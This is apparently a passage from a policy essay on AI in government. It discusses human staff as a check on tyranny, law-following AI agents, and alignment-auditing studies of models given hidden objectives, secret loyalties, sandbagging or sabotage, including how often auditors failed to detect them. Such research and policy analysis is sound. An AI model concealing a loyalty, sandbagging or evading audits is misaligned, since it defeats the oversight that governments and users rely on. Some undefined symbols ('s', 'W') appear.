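A government could require people, rather than AI systems, to carry out all arrests and seizures. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) share Forethought's view that human staff guard against tyranny because they may refuse to obey. An article in Lawfare adds that soldiers have a legal duty to disobey an unlawful order, while nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system for obeying one.

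Human staff also help a tax collector keep s above zero after a software supplier withdraws, provided they can find a building, read a court order and freeze a bank account without the supplier's software. They must do this work regularly, not just approve whatever the software recommends, because people forget skills they don't use.

O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of going further and barring AI agents from government, though they take no firm position. A ban would deny citizens better and cheaper services. Officials may need trustworthy AI systems to supervise untrustworthy ones, which people might be unable to evaluate unaided. A country that refused to use AI might also fall behind rivals that used it. These arguments are stronger for intelligence analysis than for seizing a factory, where a few days' delay rarely matters. A better objection to relying on people is that they can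 be disloyal too, as Pennsylvania's company police were.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

As an alternative, O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents that obey the law even when the people they serve tell them not to. They would start with high-stakes settings such as government, and would bar agents from certain government jobs unless someone could demonstrate that the agents reliably followed the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, this extends an old principle of agency law, under which a person acting for someone else remains accountable for breaking the law.

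In one example, a prison warden punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. He can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies only to persons and the state may be immune. An AI system does not fear prison or losing its job, so its designers would have to build in the reluctance that these fears give people.

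A law-following accounting system in a polluting firm would refuse to file a return that hid 60 tonnes of emissions. Inspectors would have less to find, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect the state to need much less law enforcement. Such a system in a tax office would refuse an illegal order to drop a case. This could raise s, because a company would have to influence legislators or judges openly instead of quietly influencing one official.

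But many outcomes that weaken a tax are legal. Nigeria's petroleum minister had the power to permit flaring for a few cents, and a law-following system would have processed the permits. Such a system could also help a company reorganise to stay just below a tax threshold. A supplier can also lawfully let its contract expire, so W stays the same.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports other difficulties. Designers would have to decide whether a system follows the text of a law or its purpose, a question on which judges disagree. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and some rules might become much harsher if nobody could bend them. Regulators would also need a way to tell whether a system was law-abiding enough. But few participants disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions will deter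 AI agents in government less than they deter human officials.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people. Something harmless when one person does it may do damage when millions of AI agents do it at once, and legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI. Lawmakers could update the laws, but until they did, a law-following system would be no better than the existing law.

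### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

An AI system that secretly served its developer might also appear law-abiding. Researchers have studied whether auditors could tell the difference by planting hidden dispositions in AI models and asking other people or AI systems to find them.

In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, one team gave a language model a hidden objective and trained the model to conceal it. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that the auditors' methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and analysing its training data. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated auditor uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

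In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell which of five AI models were concealing their abilities. Two of the five were doing so. The auditors had 160 working hours to question the models and examine their internal workings, then another 80 in which they could also retrain them.

Three larger or more specialised tests followed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher two hours to sort five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work without having learned to hide it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model many times with different tools and could make ten guesses each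 time. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in certain situations.

| Test | What the auditors could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 exercise | Three teams had the model and its training data; one could only question the model | Three of four teams; the team that could only ask questions failed |
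| Taylor and colleagues | Questions and the model's internal workings | One of five models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus retraining | Two of five |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The developer's own auditing system and a human expert | Five of five |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation plus the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |
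| Lamerton and Roger | Questions, without knowing whom the model served | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Questions, knowing whom it served | At most 17% |

The perfect score comes from the easiest test, and even there the automated auditor alone found only one of the three saboteurs. The human expert found the other two by reading individual conversations. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, success averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools.

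These percentages don't estimate how often an audit would catch a real hidden loyalty, because the researchers planted the behaviours and mostly used models smaller than the leading commercial ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted this way may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually in training. But their investigator was also a fairly small AI model, and a better one might find more.

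The tests suggest that access to training data matters. It helped in the 2025 exercise, and Lamerton and Roger also found that checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. In *AuditBench*, tools that used access to the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tools that only fed the model text and read its replies. But these text-only tools prompted the model in ways that ordinary chat products usually don't allow, so a government would still need more than a normal subscription.

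According to the Foundation for American Innovation, most outside auditors can only query a model, so a state has little reason to be reassured when such an audit finds nothing. The state could require training data, special prompting access and the right to retrain the model in any contract for tax, court or police work. But the developer would still choose which data to hand over, and one that had planted a loyalty in the model would presumably leave out the evidence. The state would need proof that the files it received were the ones the developer had used, or inspectors present during training.

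Audits can also raise false alarms. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' test, the auditors wrongly accused all three honest models. Suppose that one model in 20 has a hidden loyalty, and that an audit flags 58 percent of disloyal models and 10 percent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 29 disloyal ones and 95 honest ones, so more than three quarters of the flagged models would be honest. A company could reasonably dispute a failed audit, and a government that acted on every one would soon run short of suppliers. The government would do better to treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further.

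The Foundation for American Innovation also wants Congress to assign the auditing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body outside the executive's control. It thinks the American executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a company, but not for loyalty to the president or to officials. AI companies might welcome this arrangement because they could tell an official who wanted a secret favour that the auditors would catch it, though that reply would be more convincing if audits were more reliable.

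A reliable audit helps only if the government can act on its findings. If auditors found that a tax office's only system favoured its developer, officials could stop using it and lose W at once, or keep using it while they looked for a replacement. During that search, they could check the system's most important decisions by hand only if they had kept enough trained staff.
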